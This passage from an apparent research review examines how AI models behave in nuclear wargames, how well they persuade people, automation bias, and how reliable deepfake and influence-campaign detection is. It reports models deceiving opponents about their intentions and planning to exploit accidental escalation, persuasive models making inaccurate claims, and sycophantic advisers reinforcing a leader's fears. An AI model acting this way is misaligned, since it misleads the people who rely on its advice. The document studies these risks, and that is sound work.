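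A little over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans for the second scenario anyway, without a report to prompt them. Many made it central to those plans.

The game is also evidence against the idea that fear of an imminent attack readily leads to a first strike. Every team in the second scenario had read that the neighbour might strike first with nuclear weapons, and about nine in ten still did not use their own. However, the teams had far longer than seven minutes to think, and they decided as a group. One player, acting as the country's leader, reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons, but an American president's advisers have no power to do either.

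### Senior officials in Cold War games

Only about a quarter of those players had worked in government. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied senior American officials, using declassified records of Cold War games in which they faced a possible nuclear war. The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, an outline of his research, explains why he studied officials. Other researchers had questioned whether the American public objects to nuclear use, but the public does not decide whether to use the weapons.

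The officials decided against launching nuclear attacks. They wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation, and they also worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would be more effective. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, points out that every real leader except President Truman has also decided against nuclear attacks.

False information could weaken some of these reasons. An official who expects retaliation might stop expecting it after reading a false report that a cyberattack had disabled the enemy's missiles, which would fit the pattern in Schneider and colleagues' game. A single forged report seems less likely to remove an official's concern about being remembered as the person who used a nuclear weapon. However, Pauly's evidence comes from one country and from a period when officials had no AI advisers.

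### Experts and early language models

When the US military first tried computer models as wargame players, play became more "rational" but also involved more nuclear use, according to Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) in *Human vs. Machine*. They cite Emery (2021), whose *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* is a history of wargames at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Emery notes that, unlike the computer players, many of the people at RAND had fled or lived through the Second World War.

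In January 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in which large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, ran invented countries. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise the study as finding that most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use.

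Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional crisis between American and Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o nine, so the newer models were not more like people. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon choose targets, so the newer models were not simply more aggressive.

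The models imitated a group of experts badly. Their simulated players hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis.

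The results for the human teams are more useful for understanding influence. Their choices changed significantly depending on whether they read that China wanted to escalate or to keep the status quo, but not with what they read about the new weapon's accuracy or its crew's training. This fits Jervis's argument that leaders act on their perception of the adversary. However, what the teams read about China was true within the game, so the study measures how such a belief affects decisions without testing whether a lie could create it.

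### Payne's games and the 95 per cent figure

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) is a more elaborate study from King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear states in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

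Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, for example by announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. He also writes that 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21, "saw tactical nuclear use". However, he counts every game that reached the step called "Limited Nuclear Use" or any step above it, and two of the higher steps are threats to launch a strategic strike. Random accidents also moved some choices up by one to three steps, which could carry a side to that step or beyond. The number of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower than 20. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents took GPT-5.2 there twice after it had chosen a slightly lower step.

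The figure is also a share of games, not of decisions. An average game lasted about 16 turns, in which the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it at least once. Payne's models clearly chose it more often than that, but far less than 95 per cent of the time.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models received a description of each action in words, without a number, but they could track the changes in territory. None of them chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". He suggests that their training may be responsible, but a game in which concessions lead to defeat could produce the same behaviour.

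The models behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In open-ended games against the other models, GPT-5.2 never won, and the highest step it typically reached was moving nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent, and its highest step was typically between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning. If a model reacts to deadlines this way, a planted false deadline might lead it to give an official worse advice. But the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so Payne cannot fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

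Models in these games often misled each other. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once it was choosing nuclear steps, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust even though they could see its record. When an accident caused an escalation, only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Some models planned to exploit the confusion instead of explaining the mistake.

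One of the scenarios comes close to a false warning of attack. The briefing reported "with high confidence" that the opponent was in the last stage of preparing a massive nuclear strike. Both sides seem to have received this briefing, so each got a warning about a decision the other had not yet made. In one game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude reasoned on the fourth turn that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. Two games are too few to show which reaction is typical. The briefing also told the models that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, which an honest intelligence officer would not tell a president.

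### Models that recommend an action

An official is more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it run a crisis. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested such advice in a study published in August 2026. They asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The scenarios used real countries as the states seeking advice. The researchers put every question to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

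In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these answers recommended only threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use more often than any other model, but only 1.9 per cent of the time, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. These low rates suggest that much of the nuclear use in Payne's games came from the long contest and its rules, although the two studies used different models and questions.

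The wording of a question could change the models' advice. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response, three of the eight models recommended nuclear options more often. Someone who got similar sentences into a staff paper might therefore tilt the advice a commander receives. The advice also varied by country, with seven of the eight models recommending nuclear options most often to North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

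The models were also inconsistent. When asked each escalation question five times, with the options in a new order each time, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of the questions. This makes it harder for a deceiver to predict what a model will advise, but it also lets an officer who dislikes one answer ask again and perhaps get one they prefer. Automation bias might lead officials to accept a bad recommendation, but the study did not test this, because no official read the models' advice.

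### No real stakes, and often no real countries

Players may take more risks in a wargame because nobody dies, or they may be more careful because colleagues and researchers are watching. Schneider and colleagues argue that a long discussion makes a game more absorbing than a questionnaire. When they compared an online version of their game with an identical survey, 97.5 per cent of players understood the scenario, against 73 per cent of survey respondents. But even an absorbing game cannot reproduce the intense fear that Payne thinks helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

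Models may treat a simulated crisis as fiction and write the dramatic ending that such stories often have. Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only acting as military leaders, and the results did not change significantly. This is weak evidence against the problem, because the models may have treated both versions as fiction. Payne's two states also resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so his models could have drawn on Cold War writing about nuclear strategy. He answers that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefing. This shows that the setting did not determine their choices, but it could still have influenced them.

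Schneider and colleagues used invented countries so that officials would not worry about revealing secrets, and so that opinions about one real dispute would not shape the results. Even so, 59 per cent of the players said they had thought of a real country, and they named many different ones. In Jensen and colleagues' test of AI models, the results varied with the country, so a finding about an invented state may not hold for India or Russia. Models also go out of date quickly. Newer versions have replaced the ones Payne tested, as he expected.

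### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave human players forged information and recorded whether they believed it. None compared officials who had an AI adviser with officials who did not. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* argues that studying how AI influences real people facing hard decisions should be a top priority, and that governments and funders should pay for more experimental wargames. Schneider (2026) has since written about cyberattacks that exploit trust in nuclear command networks, but that work is theoretical and does not include a wargame.

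Most existing wargames begin after the players have accepted the briefing, so they leave out the official's decision to believe a report and the chance for somebody else to correct it, two of the steps at which a deception could fail. An experiment could test both steps with existing methods. Organisers could hide a forged report among genuine ones for some teams, let every team check its reports with other sources, and record who doubted the forgery, how long that took and what the team had ordered by then. They could also give some teams ten minutes to decide and others three hours, and let the leader overrule the cabinet in half of the games.

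## Experiments on persuasion, and whether officials differ from the public

Persuasion experiments measure changes in belief, which most wargames leave out. Researchers ask people for an opinion, present them with an argument, and ask again. The participants in the largest studies of AI persuasion were paid members of the public, so the results are relevant here only to the extent that officials would react the same way.

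### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between the participants who talked to that persuader and the control group.

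The human persuaders included the winners of a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered them prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any of these groups did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
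|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

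The AI seems to have won simply by writing more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. But the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text. An intelligence service could prepare a dossier in advance, so its human officers might do better than the debaters did.

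In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Giving money away is better evidence of persuasion than moving a slider, but only a small amount was at stake.

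### What makes a model persuasive, and how long it lasts

In an earlier and larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of these effects. They tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues.

Tailoring messages to each person added only 0.43 points on average. No method of tailoring added more than one point, even when the model had the person's own explanation of their view and nine facts about them, such as age and party. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a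 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

The result on tailoring is evidence against the fear that an attacker could use a leader's psychological profile to find the exact words to persuade them. But the profiles in these experiments came from a few survey answers, and a spy agency may know a president far better than that. It would probably use that knowledge to choose which report to forge and when to send it, and the experiments did not test either choice.

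Persuasive models were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, fact-checking rated 62 per cent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a model told to invent information became no more persuasive. Someone who wants to shift a leader's opinion of an adversary may therefore do just as well with carefully selected true claims. They would still have to lie to make an official believe in an attack that is not happening.

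A chat with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for the newer GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. Forged cables and planted intelligence reports would lack this advantage because they are one-way messages. To gain it, an attacker would have to correspond with the official for some time, or corrupt an AI assistant that the official already uses.

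The effects fade. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 project kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the opinion questions with 2,782 people from their newer experiments, typically ten months after their conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. No effect on donations remained after four and a half months. One conversation would therefore do little to sustain a false picture of an adversary for years, though the fading would hardly matter in a crisis that lasts a week. A longer-lasting effect would require repeated conversations, and nobody yet knows whether their effects add up.

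### Do officials react like the public?

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both elites and ordinary people. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that, of the 162 pairs of effects he compared, more than 98 per cent did not differ in direction and almost 90 per cent did not differ in size. Elite samples are usually small, so some real differences may have gone unnoticed. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite several studies that found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear questions, which matter most here.

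They then ran their own nuclear experiment on two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people, and on 117 members of Parliament (MPs). In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia had invaded Estonia, and President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read a vague warning and then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Putin would give the order, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Each member of the public read one version, and the MPs read both.

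The explicit threat had a large effect on the public. In the first sample, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35 to 56 per cent. Among MPs, the perceived likelihood of nuclear use rose by only about four points. Automating the threat added another 12 points in the first public sample but less than one point among MPs, and the increase among MPs could be due to chance. Part of the gap between the public and MPs may come from the wording, since the first sample read a more dramatic description of the automated system.

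Even so, the MPs' support for defying the warning was 13 points lower after the automated threat than after the vague one. Like the public, they moved towards backing down, so an attacker who wanted a war could not assume that frightening officials would make them fight.

Few MPs will ever hold authority over weapons, and these MPs were answering a questionnaire. But politicians also respond to voters. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of refusing.

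### Following a machine's advice

An officer who identifies aircraft has seconds to decide and little time for argument. The danger is automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with part of the picture hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

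People with a moderate amount of experience with AI were the most likely to switch answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one score. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the lowest score, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. However, switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these figures measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them. The estimates for high scores are also uncertain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

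In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials.

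This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to take advice. A gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

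Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, whether it was an AI or a person. That is sensible, but a deceiver could exploit it by planting false data in a system with a good record. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. Operators may therefore be less likely to question a corrupted output from a warning system that has been reliable.

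Distrusting a system that is correct can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner as an example. In their account, the ship's system identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry had attributed the error to misreading.

### What protects officials and what exposes them

Expertise gives officials modest protection. In the 2026 conversations, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew a fair amount about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A president may also have to decide about a subject outside their expertise, such as radar returns.

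Staff probably matter more. The participants faced the persuader alone, while a head of state has people who screen callers, check claims and argue back. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a very persuasive AI may be unable to reach its targets, because authentication and verification limit access to many channels. This protection depends on staff doing their jobs, as the hoax call to President Zardari showed.

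Officials also know that people try to manipulate them, while the participants had little reason for suspicion. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Suspecting that a hostile government is behind a message might protect officials better than a label would.

Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people. Many of them may have had fairly weak views on British policy. A leader who has distrusted a rival state for 20 years would be harder to persuade to trust it but, as Jervis argued, would also too readily accept evidence that fitted that distrust. An attacker would therefore find it easier to increase the distrust than to reverse it.

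Information overload is another weakness. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that miscalculation would be especially likely if policymakers in a crisis had to handle huge amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure, but they did not test this. Their argument fits the finding that persuasion grew with the number of claims, true or false, since people cannot check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

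Officials may be most exposed to influence through trusted aides. The persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. An attacker who could not reach a president might reach an adviser, who has fewer staff and answers more of their own messages. None of these experiments measured how much of an AI's influence remains when one person passes it on to another.

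### Flattery without an attacker

A chatbot can also mislead a leader without anyone intending to deceive them. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model can therefore learn to agree with its user even when the evidence contradicts the user's view. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model too flattering.

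Suppose a leader suspects that a neighbouring state is preparing to attack and asks an AI adviser whether the latest troop movements support that view. The question shows which answer the leader expects. A sycophantic model describes the movements as worrying and lists reasons, all of which may be true, but it may leave out the harmless explanations because the leader didn't ask for them. The leader becomes more certain and asks a more loaded question, and the next answer supports the suspicion more strongly.

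Bayes' rule shows the size of the error, again with invented numbers. Suppose the leader first puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, and assumes that the adviser is three times as likely to agree if an attack is coming as if it is not. After one agreeable answer, the leader's estimate rises to 56 per cent, and after a second to 79 per cent. But if the adviser would have agreed in either case, its answers are not evidence, and the estimate should have stayed at 30 per cent.

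Courtiers have always told rulers what they want to hear, and rulers sometimes learn to discount such advice because they know courtiers want promotion. A leader may not discount software in the same way. About 46 per cent of Horowitz and Kahn's participants agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people. A leader can also consult a chatbot in private, so no adviser hears the question or can object. If staff draft their papers with similar models, the leader may get the same agreeable analysis from several people and mistake it for a consensus.

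The experiments on persuasion give little evidence of how strong this effect would be, because researchers chose in advance the positions the models argued for. Flattery would probably strengthen an existing view more than it would create a new one. That could still matter if a leader was undecided between waiting and acting.

### From a donation to a launch order

A shift of 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100 can turn a mild opponent of a policy into a mild supporter. But an AI may not be able to raise a leader's willingness to launch nuclear weapons by 13 points, because nearly every leader starts close to zero and the effect may be different there. Even within the experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders varied from 3.7 to 8.7 points depending on people's initial opinions.

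The participants also had little to lose by changing their minds. A donor lost at most £1, and somebody who came to support a housing policy did not have to act on that view. A launch order would kill people, could not be recalled and might bring retaliation against the leader's own family. There would also be less time for persuasion, since the typical conversation lasted twice as long as the seven minutes an American president would have under Blair's timetable.

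However, if a leader already intends to retaliate against an attack, an influence operation might only need to convince them that one has begun, without persuading anyone that nuclear war is desirable. The large persuasion experiments measured opinions about policies and willingness to donate, so they provide little evidence about how easily someone accepts a false report of fact. The aircraft task comes closer to that, but participants faced no consequences for misidentifying a friendly plane.

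None of these experiments tested whether an AI or a person could talk an official into ordering a launch, and apparently no other published experiment has. The study of MPs is closest in subject, but its questions were about how to respond to a Russian threat, not whether to fire a British missile. The persuasion results are more relevant to the smaller decisions that come before a launch, such as whether to raise an alert or reject a ceasefire. Officials can take days over those decisions, consult a chatbot while deciding, and expect to be able to reverse them.

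## How detectable such influence would be

An influence operation that persuades an official can still fail if someone notices it before the official acts. How hard the operation is to notice depends on what the deceiver has falsified.

A forged item, such as a cloned voice or an altered photograph, may carry traces of how it was made, which an analyst or a program can look for in the file. A false identity may involve no forged file. The man who telephoned President Zardari in 2008 posing as a minister did not need a synthetic voice, so a test for synthetic speech might not have caught him. Exposing him required information from outside the call, such as whom the real minister had spoken to that evening.

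A coordinated campaign is even harder to detect, because each message may look like one person's honest opinion. The deception is the hidden link between the accounts, which investigators find only by comparing many of them, often across several companies' services. A slow bias in which true reports reach a leader is the hardest to detect, because every report is genuine and a checker would have to know which others the leader never received.

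This ranking has exceptions, since a clumsy campaign can be easier to catch than an excellent voice clone. But fewer people can compare hundreds of accounts than can examine one file, and fewer still know everything a leader was not told.

### People's accuracy on forged items

People do little better than guessing at detecting deepfakes. *As good as chance*, a review that pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants, puts their average accuracy at 55.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They did best on audio, at 62 per cent, and worst on text, at 52, but the uncertainty was so wide that even the audio result could be chance. Training, help from AI and similar aids raised accuracy to 65 per cent. A newer review that covers only still pictures of faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), found 56.1 per cent accuracy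 across 36 studies, and 62.2 per cent in experiments that tried to improve it.

These averages may not apply to an official who knows the person being imitated. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, lists familiarity with the subject among the factors that affect accuracy, so a minister who has talked to a counterpart for years might do better than a stranger. But the participants knew that some of the material was fake and only had to judge it. An official who answers a call during a crisis is thinking about what the caller wants, and so might do worse.

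### Detectors outside the laboratory

Companies that sell detectors report much better figures. The vendor's paper *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) claims 99.93 per cent accuracy on speech, or three errors in 4,524 files. The vendor reported this result itself, from a commercial leaderboard, and high scores on prepared test sets have been poor predictors of performance elsewhere.

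Three research groups have tested this on harder material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used video, audio and images that people had flagged as suspicious online. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated in public and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used new fakes, made by having nine video generators generate footage continuing from the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events.

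The first two rows of the table below use AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine file. The third uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on fakes and on genuine items. Guessing scores 50 per cent on both.

| Study | Detectors | Score on older test sets | Score on the new material |
|---|---|---|---|
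| Chandra and colleagues | Nine free detectors for video, audio or images | 87–100% | 43–63% |
| Liang and colleagues | Seven video and image detectors | 68–99% | 44–57% on average, depending on the generator |
| Yu and colleagues | Ten image detectors | Up to 95% | 50–67% |

Commercial detectors did better in Chandra and colleagues' test, with a best accuracy of 78 per cent on video, 82 on images and 89 on audio. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips. They estimated that trained human analysts would be at least 90 per cent accurate, but analysts have to find the original source and check who published it, which takes longer than running a program.

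The images in Yu and colleagues' collection included small edits to real photographs, such as the removal of two parked vehicles to suggest that a fire hazard was gone. At least three quarters of the detectors passed 37 per cent of the fakes as real. General-purpose AI models did better than the specialised detectors, partly because they could use information about events. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire because it had information that the sign had survived. In a new crisis, a model would have no such information to use.

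Crisis video, the material most like what a deceiver might send to an official, gave some of the worst results. When Liang and colleagues set the seven detectors to flag 5 per cent of real videos by mistake, the detectors caught an average of between 2.8 and 7.5 per cent of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging videos at random would have caught 5 per cent. Human reviewers recognised 53 per cent of the videos from commercial generators as fake. When the researchers simulated the effects of sharing videos online, one group of AI models trained to detect fakes caught 1.4 per cent of them, down from 46 per cent.

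Fake voices are also hard to detect during live calls. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that most voice detectors need the complete recording. With such a detector, an official would hear the threat before learning whether the voice was fake.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if forgeries are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intelligence staff receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are forgeries. Its detector catches 95 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine messages. It would then flag 95 forgeries and 4,995 genuine messages.

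| | Forged | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged messages, under 2 per cent, are forgeries. If each message took five minutes to check, the staff would need about 424 hours. After a few weeks of this, many would probably stop taking the flags seriously.

The detector is still useful when someone already doubts a message. It is 19 times as likely to flag a forgery as a genuine message, so by Bayes' rule a flag multiplies the odds of forgery by 19. For a routine message, that raises the probability of forgery from 0.1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. If an officer thinks a strange message has a 50 per cent chance of being forged, a flag raises that to 95 per cent.

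Real detectors would do worse than this invented one. The best system in Yu and colleagues' test caught 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of genuine photographs. At those rates, the staff would get about 1,630 flags, of which 60 would be correct, and would get no warning about the other 40 forgeries. The video detectors in Liang and colleagues' test would catch between three and eight of the 100 forgeries and raise the same 4,995 false alarms.

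### Campaigns that investigators found

A campaign leaves more evidence than a single forgery because its operators have to repeat themselves. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, regularly describes the campaigns it finds on its own service. It had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and hacking as well as influence operations, according to the October 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. The June 2025 report of the same title describes ten cases, among them covert influence attempts that may have had links to Russia and Iran.

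In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) named four covert influence operations. Investigators linked one set of accounts because six X users had posted text that matched comments from a single ChatGPT account, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). In another case, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on other secret operations, and OpenAI inferred from those reports that the effort was large and sustained.

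A few months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) similarly announced bans on two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States, and they too asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Such an institute matters more here than a crowd of fake users, because an official's staff are more likely to read an expert's paper than an anonymous post.

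These cases show that investigators can catch operators who put their plans and drafts into a service that a company monitors. An intelligence agency that ran a freely available model on its own computers would leave no such record with a developer. Careless operators are therefore probably overrepresented in the published cases. Nobody knows how many careful ones are missing, so the forty networks might be most of the total or a small part of it.

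Two independent searches could, in principle, give an estimate of the total number of operations. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one company found 40 operations, another found 30, and ten appeared on both lists. A method that biologists use to count animals would suggest about 120 in all. But companies share leads and look for similar mistakes by the operators, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

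An operation against one official would also be smaller than these campaigns. It might need a dozen messages instead of thousands of posts, so investigators would have little repetition to find.

### Time to detection and time to decide

An automated detector can return a score within seconds, but on present evidence the score is too unreliable to establish whether a country is under attack. More reliable answers take longer. Yu and colleagues note that a small edit to a photograph may go unnoticed until days after publication, when a reporter finds the original or the person who altered it explains how. In the hoaxes that reached officials between 2008 and 2026, corrections took between a few hours and about four days.

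All of these would come too late to help an air-defence crew or officials responding to a missile warning. If a forged video or call reaches a president during a missile warning, staff may have time for one phone call to the supposed sender.

Most crises last long enough for a correction that takes a day, but some barely do. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 lasted about as long as it took to correct the false Vahidi quotation in 2026. A deceiver can also choose when to release a forgery, and would gain by waiting until a deadline was close.

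Campaigns and slow bias may run for months or years before a crisis, which leaves much more time to detect them, though nobody has a deadline for doing so. Once a crisis begins, exposing the campaign may not undo its effect, because the leader has already adopted the campaign's picture of the adversary and may no longer remember where it came from.

### Genuine messages that people dismiss

Suspicion of fakes can also lead people to reject genuine recordings. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, had 1,768 people listen to recordings in an online game and judge whether each was real or fake. Accuracy on fake speech was 71.2 per cent, close to the 72.9 per cent in a similar 2021 study. Accuracy on genuine speech was 64.1 per cent, down from 72.7 in 2021, so listeners called more than a third of the genuine recordings fake.

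Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more distrustful, and they may be right, but the comparison has weaknesses. Some of the genuine recordings were new in 2026, so the clips may have been harder to judge. About half of the clips in the game were fake, far more than most people encounter in daily life, so players had good reason to be suspicious. The result may also be specific to speech, since Stockner and colleagues found that people judged genuine faces more accurately than fake ones.

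Software could lead to the same error, as the base-rate example shows. An official who discarded every flagged message would stop 95 forgeries but also lose 4,995 genuine messages. One of those might be a rival's assurance that a missile launch was only a test. A flagged message would still be 98 per cent likely to be genuine, but a red label on the screen would make that hard to remember.

Dismissing a message is sometimes safer than believing it. Petrov's disbelief in 1983 helped keep a false alarm from spreading, and a leader who ignores a genuine threat at least does not fire because of it. Disbelief is more dangerous when the message is a reassurance, a ceasefire offer or an admission that a shot was an accident. These messages are the most likely to calm a crisis, but officials have reason to doubt them because an adversary has an obvious motive to fake them.

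A detector's verdict can mislead even when it is correct, because it only addresses whether somebody used AI, and the official needs to know whether the event took place. A detector would have been right to flag the AI mock-up of the American naval base in Bahrain in 2026, but the damage in the image was real. Genuine photographs also circulate with false dates, and a detector would find no sign of AI in them.

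### An AI adviser that steers its user

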